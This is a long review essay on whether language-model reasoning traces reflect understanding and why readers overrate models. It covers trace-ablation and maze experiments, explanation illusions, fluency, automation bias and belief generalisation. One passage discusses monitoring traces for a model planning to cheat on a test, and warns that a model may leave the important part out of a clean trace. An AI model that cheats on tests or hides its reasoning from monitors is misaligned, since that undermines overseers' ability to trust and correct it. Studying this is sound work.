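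The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B working on 15 school arithmetic problems. In one, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. Participants saw the trace up to a target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters", and had to choose which of four earlier sentences the model needed in order to write it:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
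- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- D: a proposal to understand the components first

The right answer is C. Without it, the model starts the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find", and participants saw that altered opening as a clue. B is tempting because it contains the 60-metre figure, but the model can still find that figure in the original question if B is removed.

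Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions like this. On average they got 29 per cent right, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and the best participant scored 48 per cent. Neither a science background nor spending longer on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right only 40 per cent of the time. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's traces but 20.9 per cent on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have had a fairly consistent idea of which sentences mattered, but one that was wrong for Qwen-3.

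The problems were easy arithmetic, which the models always got right and may hardly have needed a trace to solve. The results might differ for harder problems, or for commercial models whose raw traces outsiders can't see. Removing one sentence at a time also misses the effect of any information that appears twice. The model may well use the 60 metres, but deleting one mention has no effect while another remains. The test concerns what leads the model to write its next sentence, which is not quite the same as what supports its answer, so someone could fail the sprint question and still follow the arithmetic. Participants also didn't say whether they thought the model understood the problem, so their low scores don't show that they overestimated its understanding.

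### Should anyone call it thinking?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University thinks it is a mistake to call a model's intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that phrases such as "aha" and "wait a minute" imitate human scratch work and aren't evidence of a sudden realisation. They accept that a trace may contain passages people can follow as reasoning, but they regard this as accidental and no basis for trusting the answer.

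Their main evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. They trained one group only on mazes and solutions. A second group's training data also included the steps that A\*, a standard search algorithm, took on each maze. For a third group, the researchers shuffled these traces so that each maze came with the search steps for a different one.

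| Training | Familiar kind of maze solved | Cave-like maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

Training on irrelevant traces helped as much as training on correct ones. Even models trained on correct traces could write an invalid trace and then a valid path. In a separate test on the hardest mazes, only about half of the correct solutions came after a valid trace.

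This is strong evidence that a trace doesn't have to make sense to be useful. It is weaker evidence about large language models' traces, because these models learn from ordinary writing before they learn to produce long traces. Valmeekam and colleagues partly answer that objection with broadly similar results from a pretrained model of 8 billion parameters, but that is still a small model. And when the model trained on correct traces solved a familiar maze, its trace was valid 97.7 per cent of the time. A model can evidently learn to do without meaningful steps, but these results don't show how often large models do.

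Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), saying that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He points to the published chain of thought behind OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. But OpenAI published a rewritten summary, as the article notes, so readers can't use it to judge the original.

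Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer an account of how the text could be necessary and still not explain anything. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each time it starts again from the text so far:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here S(k) is the text after k tokens, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. On this account, only the text carries information from one round to the next. It is the state of the computation, meaning what the process needs to continue.

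A language model that writes out its reasoning can be compared to a person solving a problem whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The notes would be essential, but most of the mental work would never reach the board, and the notes could be in a private shorthand. Similarly, a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to get to 42, but that list doesn't show how the program combines them. The program could also store every number with 10 added and subtract the 10 before each calculation, in which case anyone who took the list literally would be wrong about which numbers it was using.

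The account fits the sprint question, since "let me break this down" contains no information about sprints but affects what the model writes next. However, it doesn't show that models use a private code. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human language may make models more likely to use words in roughly their ordinary sense.

### What the text is good for

Both sides of this dispute accept that generating a trace tends to improve answers, and the results on hard science questions suggest that the model works out part of the answer as it writes. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes showed large shifts between answers. That counts against treating these phrases as pure imitation, although the evidence was mixed on whether they appeared at the same moment as the shifts.

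Developers also read traces to catch misbehaviour, such as a model planning to cheat on a test. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the trace as a scratchpad for memory and planning, and argues that it may reveal enough for monitoring without being a full account. This seems right when a trace contains something suspicious, since a single sentence about cheating is enough to prompt an investigation, even if half the other sentences had no effect on the answer. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is much less informative, because the model may have left the important part out.

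A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is correct often doesn't need the rationale to be faithful. If the chatbot recalled that the glass won't overflow and added the displacement argument afterwards, the argument is still sound, and the reader can check it. A faithful rationale can also be wrong, since the chatbot that predicted an overflow may have reasoned exactly as it said.

Faithfulness matters more when the reader uses the rationale to guess how the model will do on other questions. If the model used displacement to reach its answer, it has a fair chance of answering correctly when the steel bolt is frozen into the ice. If it only remembered the puzzle, it will probably get that case wrong, and it may well give the same explanation about displacement.

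## Why do readers take a good explanation as a sign of understanding?

People who can explain something well usually understand it, which is why exams work. A student might memorise why melting ice doesn't raise the water level in a glass, but a follow-up question, such as what happens if the ice contains a steel bolt, tends to reveal that they don't understand it.

How far a good explanation should change a listener's mind depends on how often someone without understanding could produce it. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds, meaning the chance that the speaker understands divided by the chance that they don't:

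odds after = odds before × P(good explanation | understands) ÷ P(good explanation | doesn't understand)

Suppose that half the students in a class understand buoyancy, and that 80 per cent of those who understand it can explain the ice puzzle well, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. A good explanation multiplies the odds of understanding by eight, so a teacher who hears one should be about 89 per cent sure that the student understands. Now suppose that a chatbot would write a good explanation 95 per cent of the time if it understood buoyancy and 85 per cent of the time if it didn't. A reader who was 50 per cent sure that the chatbot understood should be only 53 per cent sure after reading a good explanation. A reader who judges the chatbot like a student will therefore badly overestimate it. The chatbot figures are plausible because the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested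 often misapplied concepts that they had defined correctly.

### What people mean by "understands"

When people say that someone understands something, they seem to expect that person to cope with related problems as well. *Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) compared this with what people mean by "knows". In one experiment, 99 adults read about Edward, a student who gradually learns why the dinosaurs died out. At first he doesn't know that an asteroid was involved. Then he learns that an asteroid caused the extinction but can't say how. Later he learns that debris blocked the sunlight and stopped plants growing, and finally he can also explain why other asteroids had no such effect. Half of the participants rated whether Edward knew why the dinosaurs died out, and the other half rated whether he understood why. Both ratings rose at every stage, but after the first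 stage the ratings for understanding were always lower than those for knowing.

Another experiment used eight characters who accidentally make an "X" appear on a computer screen. Their grasp of computers ranged from almost none to better than anyone else's. The 65 participants rated each character's knowledge and understanding of why the X appeared, and how good the character would be to consult about a technical computer problem. The consulting ratings correlated more strongly with understanding (0.74 on average) than with knowledge (0.68). When the question was only how to make an X appear, the two correlations were equal. In a follow-up with 47 people, understanding also better predicted whether participants thought the character could fix a computer problem without help.

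The everyday concept is therefore close to understanding in the working sense. The differences in correlation are modest, and Wilkenfeld and colleagues note that they don't prove people attribute understanding in order to find experts. But they suggest that a reader who decides a chatbot understands buoyancy will expect it to get the steel bolt right too.

In these experiments, participants learned exactly what each character could and couldn't explain. They could see that Edward's early knowledge was shallow because he couldn't elaborate when pressed. A chatbot nearly always elaborates, and it can add as many layers of mechanism as the user requests, correct or not. If readers judge depth by how much mechanism the text contains, a follow-up question that would expose a bluffing student may make a chatbot seem to understand more. However, all of the characters were people, and readers may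 hold software to a different standard.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge the depth of their own explanations. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell by about one point.

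The size of the drop depends on the kind of knowledge. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that it is much smaller for facts and stories than for devices and natural phenomena, and doesn't appear for procedures. After explaining how to bake chocolate chip cookies, people still think they know how. One likely reason is that people can tell when a recipe is complete, whereas an explanation of a zip can always go a level deeper. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. People therefore overrate themselves most on questions about everyday physics.

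Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood quite different things. In their three experiments, with 831 people in total, people who had tried to explain a zip, for example, thought they knew less about how snow forms. In two of the experiments, a control group copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings fell too, and in the first of these two experiments the fall was about half as large as among people who had explained something. These results cast doubt on part of the usual account, which is that trying to explain a zip shows people what they don't know about zips.

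Some of the original drop in ratings may therefore come from rating the same items twice, and some from a general loss of confidence. Neither easily explains why ratings for the cookies do not change. The illusion is probably real, but smaller and less specific than it appeared in the original experiments.

### From the reader's understanding to the model's

The illusion is about how well people think they understand things like zips and snow, not how well they think others do. It is relevant to chatbots only if the two judgments are connected.

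Readers may take a good explanation as a sign of understanding partly because they fill in its gaps themselves. The rationale that wrongly predicts an overflow doesn't mention that ice shrinks as it melts. A reader may silently assume that the volume stays the same, which completes the argument, and then credit the chatbot with having thought it through.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found something similar when 200 people judged explanations of simple prediction programs. One kind of explanation gives the smallest change in someone's details that would reverse the decision. It doesn't show which details matter most, though readers may think it does. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and another about something it left open. They read the most into the two kinds they found easiest to grasp: a ranking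 of factors by importance and a picture of how the program divides up cases. Participants who read too much into an explanation were also more confident than those who noticed the information was missing. This is good evidence that readers fill gaps without noticing, but the explanations weren't chatbot prose, and participants didn't rate whether the program understood anything.

Readers may also mistake the feeling of following an argument for having checked it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone else explains things to them. In physics, people who see something happen can feel that they know why it happened.

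Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people using an AI system that predicted whether borrowers would fall behind on a loan. In the online version, 107 people first saw 16 loan requests with only the system's predictions. They rated their understanding of the system at 4.33 out of 7 on average, where 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the factors. They then saw an explanation, a table with coloured cells showing how far each detail, such as the number of dependants, had pushed a prediction up or down. Their average rating rose to 4.75. But when they had to predict the system's output themselves, they got only 2.66 of 8 questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

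People evidently overestimated how well they understood. It's less clear that the explanations caused this, because nobody took the prediction test before seeing them. People might have done even worse then, in which case some of the rise in their sense of understanding was justified.

A third possibility is that the illusion survives because readers seldom try to restate what they have read. Chromik and colleagues had participants write 50 to 100 words on how the system made its predictions, then rate their understanding again. Ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 in a separate group of 40 people who took part with a moderator present, but only from 4.75 to 4.61 in the online group, a drop that could be chance. The online ratings dropped sharply, to 3.64, only when people saw their results on the prediction test.

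Chromik and colleagues take the overall decline as evidence of the illusion. The fall after writing with a moderator resembles Rozenblit and Keil's result, although no control group rated itself twice without writing. The fall after the test results is weaker evidence, since anyone who learns that most of their answers were wrong will probably lower their rating. The moderated group also spent longer writing, about 11 minutes compared with 7. Restating may only work when people take it seriously, and most people using a chatbot have no moderator.

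Chromik and colleagues asked people how well they themselves understood the system, not how well the system understood lending. For the illusion to inflate belief in a model's understanding, readers would have to go from "I follow this" to "whatever wrote this follows it too". *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* comes closest to this idea, hypothesizing that people may overestimate their own understanding when they mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. In that hypothesis, however, a belief about the source affects a belief about oneself, which is the reverse of the inference readers would have to make.

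The illusion could even protect people from a wrong answer, because readers who overrate their own grasp of physics may be quicker to overrule a chatbot. Meyers and colleagues describe their earlier experiments, in which people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved their opinions further towards the views of professional economists than towards the general public's. If readers see a chatbot as an expert, asking them to explain the ice puzzle first might make them trust its answer more.

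### Delivery, jargon and empty reasons

Fluency, meaning how easily a text reads, could influence readers even if they never think about mechanisms. In the best-known demonstration, *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues, 2013), students watched a one-minute video of a lecturer explaining why calico cats are nearly always female. In one version she stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke without notes. In the other she slouched, looked away and read the same script from notes. Students expected to remember about half of the material after the fluent version and about a quarter after the other, but both groups remembered about a quarter.

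The students also rated the fluent lecturer as better prepared and more effective. Those ratings are closer to a judgement about the source than anything in the studies of the illusion, but they don't measure whether students thought she understood genetics. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues followed up with a 22-minute lecture in *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors*, and delivery again affected how students saw the lecturer. Later studies of online lectures also found that fluent delivery made students think they had learned more without improving their test scores. The basic finding has held up, although a chatbot's text has no exact equivalent of a speaker's posture.

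Irrelevant technical detail has a similar effect. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Half of the explanations also contained neuroscience that added nothing to the logic. On a scale from −3 to +3, people without training in neuroscience rated the circular explanations at about −0.7 without the added neuroscience and about +0.2 with it. It barely raised their ratings of the good explanations. The added neuroscience also impressed students on a neuroscience course, but it didn't impress experts.

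This effect has replicated, though not identically. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and circular explanations. Adding pictures of brain scans to the text had no further effect. Michael et al. (2013) reached much the same conclusion about pictures after pooling ten of their own experiments with data from an influential earlier study. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, again found that the jargon mostly influenced less expert readers. Across 60 experiments, the average effect is mild. It is stronger when people see the same material with and without neuroscience, and when they rate how satisfying an explanation is instead of how convincing.

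That last difference matters for chatbots, because an explanation of the ice puzzle can satisfy readers without persuading them to fetch a towel. Length may matter as well as jargon. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people judged longer explanations more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people prefer explanations that add an uninformative label for the phenomenon.

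An empty reason may be enough to get people to agree to a request. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had five pages and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When she said she had to make copies, which told them nothing new, 93 per cent agreed, about the same as when she said she was in a rush. With 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped.

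*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a meal-planning app on behalf of an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

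| | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the algorithm (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Feels they understood its processing (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the salad, of 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues treat these results as suggestive, and the groups were too small to support a firmer conclusion. If empty explanations had no effect on whether people chose the salad, a gap as large as four to none would still occur about 9 per cent of the time. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One told users that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the word "because".

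Other experiments don't show a general placebo effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest and showed them an AI's prediction. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. This experiment bears more directly on whether people think a system understands than the salad experiment does, because it measured beliefs about how often the system was right.

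### Trust without any explanation

People sometimes credit a program with understanding even when it explains nothing. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords in what users typed and turned their sentences into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. This is only an anecdote, and wanting privacy doesn't prove that she thought ELIZA understood her. Still, it suggests that conversation can create an impression of understanding without any explanation.

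People also follow machines that don't converse. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, but the aid occasionally failed. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded only about 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events about 97 per cent of the time. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid in about two-thirds of cases.

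Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that attention is central to how people use automation. People check an automated aid less when other tasks compete for their attention, and they are more likely to attend to those tasks when the aid has been reliable. Both experts and beginners fail to check enough. Practice and instructions to check don't reliably prevent this.

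The flight aid gave no reasons, and the students could follow it without thinking that it understood flying, just as a driver can follow a satnav's wrong directions without thinking that it understands roads. So readers may accept a chatbot's wrong answer about the ice for reasons unrelated to its rationale.

### How to tell these mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, but they lead to different predictions.

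| Mechanism | What should strengthen it | What should rise | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model like a person who explains well | More causal detail | Predicted success on related questions | Seeing the model explain well and then fail |
| Overrating one's own grasp | Text that is easy to follow but leaves gaps | Readers' ratings of their own understanding | Restating the argument or applying it |
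| Surface cues | Polish, length or jargon, with the same content | Ratings of the explanation, especially a bad one | Expertise in the subject |
| Automation bias | Competing tasks and a good track record | Acceptance, even with no rationale | More attention to the evidence |

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving readers the wrong answer about the ice in four forms: alone, with an empty reason, with the full argument in clumsy prose, and with the same argument in polished prose. If automation bias alone explains why readers accept the answer, they should accept it equally often in all four. If surface cues matter most, readers should accept it more often with the polished argument than with the clumsy one, and the empty reason might persuade them nearly as often as the full argument. If readers treat the chatbot like a student, both versions of the full argument should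 make them expect the chatbot to do better with the steel bolt, and the empty reason should have little effect.

To test whether readers' overestimates of their own understanding affect their view of the chatbot, half of them would also have to restate the argument before judging the answer, while the other half spent the same amount of time copying out an unrelated text. If restating lowers readers' ratings of their own understanding but doesn't change their predictions about the bolt, then they do overestimate their understanding, but this has little to do with what they think of the chatbot.

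## Does showing reasoning make people credit a model with more understanding?

Few experiments have tested this directly, and the closest one found almost no effect. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), some participants saw a brief rationale from an AI assistant. About three-quarters of them reported noticing it, but it barely changed how intelligent they thought the assistant was. The participants who missed it may have diluted a real effect by about a quarter, which isn't enough to hide it completely. The study didn't measure whether people found the rationale useful, and a brief rationale may impress people less than a full argument.

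Other experiments have varied something close to a rationale, such as a display of "thinking" or a pause before the answer. Still others have looked at what people infer about a model after seeing it get a question right or wrong.

### Displays of thinking

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the advice appeared. One of these groups read promises of empathy in the panel, and the other read promises of expertise. The third group saw no panel. GPT-4o wrote the advice for all three groups under the same instructions.

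Cox and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the values and intentions behind its reply, and told it not to describe the reply itself. The resulting displays contained no reasoning about the problem. One person, who felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents, read that the chatbot aimed to rely on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The chatbot advised them to set aside time each week for calls or visits.

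| Average rating | Empathy display | Expertise display | No display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |

The empathy display made the chatbot seem warmer than no display did, and the expertise display raised the score for understanding and trust. The differences in competence scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Cox and colleagues say that people saw the expertise chatbot as competent, but they base this on participants' written comments.

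Three of the four items in the score for understanding and trust are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and the fourth is about trust. People can give a high score because they feel that the chatbot grasped what they wanted, without thinking that it knows much psychology. The group without a display also had no five-second pause, so the pause may explain part of the difference. One participant in the expertise group wrote that the chatbot "took some time to think through my problem".

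### Waiting and streaming

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested the effect of a pause by itself. They had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, and showed the first word of each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The rest of the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20.

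Participants also rated whether the replies showed "a correct grasp of the task's meaning and context". The delay had no detectable effect on this rating or on trust. Ratings for grasp averaged more than 6 out of 7, which left little room to rise. Even so, the result suggests that people can find a slow reply more thoughtful without thinking the model understood the task any better. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 63 said it made little or no difference.

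Evidence from everyday use suggests that watching the text appear matters more than waiting for it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same question, the site chose at random whether to stream a new answer as the model wrote it or show a stored one all at once. They found 265 texts that had appeared in both ways. These texts won 57 per cent of decisive votes when streamed and 29 per cent when shown all at once. Voters also called the instant versions superficial and incorrect more often.

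Among streamed answers, slower ones had no detectable advantage, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. Streaming may help because people value effort they can see or because text that appears gradually is easier to read, and the votes can't distinguish between these explanations. The votes also record which answer people preferred, not what they thought either model understood. But a reasoning trace usually takes time and streams onto the screen, so an experiment that compares answers with and without one may measure the effect of how the text is delivered as well as what it says.

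### What people have heard about the model

People also form a view of a model before they read anything it has written. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people read a web page about one of six models and then use that model. The page described the model accurately, or as stronger or weaker than it was. Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read an unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there.

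Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their ratings of it changed, but the quality of what they produced with it didn't. The first result is partly circular, since someone who says a model exceeded their expectations will naturally rate it more highly than before. The tasks were making an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms, and people may learn more about a model from tasks with clear right answers.

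General messages about AI can have a similar effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 470 participants either watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. The companion video raised these ratings. The machine and tool videos didn't detectably change them, although they did affect other attitudes, such as trust. The companion video had the same effect in a follow-up with 604 people nine months later. The machine video also made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves, but it didn't lower their ratings of the models' mental capacities.

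The way a language model is portrayed does not always change what people believe about it. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) varied whether a news story described a language model in human or computational terms and found no effect on the mental capacities that 529 people attributed to it. A news story may influence people less than a video made to convey one message.

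Seeing a few answers can raise ratings too. *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) studies brief exposure to ChatGPT. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), people in that study rated ChatGPT higher on both agency (planning and acting) and experience (sensing and feeling) after reading three short prompts and its replies. A good reply is some evidence that a model can plan but hardly any that it can feel pain, so the rise in both ratings looks more like a general impression of a mind than a judgement about ability. The first version of the study dates from March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, and people who have used chatbots for years may react differently.

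The wording of the question also matters a great deal. Stone's participants rated ChatGPT above infants and animals on a factor called Thinking. When Ladak and colleagues asked 975 people to what extent various AI systems could plan and exercise self-control, the systems generally scored between inanimate objects and ants. Neither set of ratings measures whether people think ChatGPT understands something specific, such as why ice floats.

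### How belief in one ability spreads to others

A belief that a model understands something is partly a belief about questions nobody has asked it yet. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such beliefs. They call the rule that people follow the human generalisation function:

b(x | x′, f)

This is the probability that a person gives to model f answering question x correctly, after seeing how it answered another question, x′. The change in belief is

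Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where b(x | f) is the person's estimate before seeing the model answer anything.

Vafa and colleagues measured this by asking people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them its response to a different question, and letting them revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, people can infer little about whether a model can do arithmetic from its correct answer to a question about a sitcom.

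Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and focused the survey on those. They collected 18,972 judgements. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT identified the one that did about 81 per cent of the time, so people's inferences follow a fairly regular pattern. Wrong answers affect beliefs more often than right ones. Across random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of people revising their estimate was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

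These inferences can make a stronger model less useful. If people choose which questions to give a model, the share that it gets right is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where h is the share of its questions that are question x, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this. The user gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Its user assumes that it can do all three and gives it equal amounts of each, so a third of its answers are wrong. The second model can do everything that the first can and more, but it makes more mistakes in use because its gap is somewhere people wouldn't expect.

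The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's beliefs matched their results, using this formula for each question:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α sets how much wrong answers count. An α of 1 represents someone who would use the model when at least 50 per cent sure it is right, and an α of 99 represents someone who would need to be 99 per cent sure. The table shows three of the models, with scores scaled to run from 0 to 1.

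| | 50% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models in the first column and the worst in the second. Its last place is weak evidence that people overrate stronger models more, because the gap in the second column is tiny and the beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think, not answers from people who had seen these models at work. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on questions it gets wrong. BERT's predictions imply that people would give every model, on average, a little over a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly.

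In one case, after seeing Llama-2 (70B) correctly track which football player ended up in which position, people became more confident that it would solve another puzzle of the same kind. The model got the second puzzle wrong, although the wording was almost identical.

### Easy mistakes and hard successes

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, which helps explain which answers change their beliefs most. They tested this with 414 school maths problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82 per cent of them and people solved 67 per cent, but ChatGPT's success did not correlate with how difficult people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's results.

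Participants also lowered their estimates most after ChatGPT failed an easy problem, and raised them most after it solved a hard one. This is sensible when judging a student, because someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people likewise expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Vafa and colleagues found that people seldom generalise between unrelated questions, so they probably make this assumption mainly about subjects that seem to need the same skill.

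Readers are unlikely to overrate a model when they can recognise its commonsense mistakes. Almost anyone can tell that walking to the car wash leaves the car behind, so a model that recommends it will probably lose credit, however well it writes, and may lose more than it should. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was generally accurate. Some errors were the sort a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food. The strange errors lowered belief in the chatbot's performance by 80 per cent more than the reasonable ones did. Only 39 per cent of the people who saw the strange errors then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more reasonable ones.

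Overestimates are more likely to concern common sense that nobody has tested. Someone who watches a model work through a difficult integral may assume it would know to drive to the car wash. They have no reason to ask, because the question would insult a person who could do the integral. A rationale could strengthen this assumption, since people expect someone who understands a subject to cope with related problems. The melting ice example differs because many readers can't see the mistake, so a wrong answer could raise their opinion of the model as much as a right one.

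Dreyfuss and Raux also found that how an AI is presented affects how far people generalise. In a longer experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose between a human and an AI for maths problems, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The best strategy was to use the AI for problems that humans found hard and humans for the rest. Half of the participants saw an AI that had a name, typed out its answers and was described as a person would be. The others saw a "black box". At the end, 34 per cent of those who saw the humanlike AI chose it for everything, compared with 15 per cent of those who saw the black box.

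The models in these studies are now several generations old. Newer models may have fewer surprising gaps, so people who make the same kinds of inferences would be wrong less often. But newer models also solve much harder problems, which should make those people more confident about the models' other abilities. Vafa and colleagues point out that people may generalise differently as they learn more about language models. Their survey didn't vary whether an answer came with a rationale, and they suggest studying how explanations affect people's inferences.

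### The argument about deference

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to hand over their own judgement. It makes a conceptual argument and presents no new data.

Lack and colleagues start from the wording of reasoning traces. People use phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" to describe their own thinking, so these phrases invite readers to see the model as thinking too. The researchers call this a vehicle for deference, not a cause of it. We know that other people think, but we wouldn't ask all of them to calculate a drug dose. Readers defer only if they also believe that the model knows more or reasons better than they do, a belief that Lack and colleagues trace to decades of marketing and headlines about AI beating experts. A reader who holds this belief may let the model's verdict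 replace their own weighing of the evidence, and may also commit what the paper calls the fallacy of composition, by taking success at a narrow task as proof of much wider competence.

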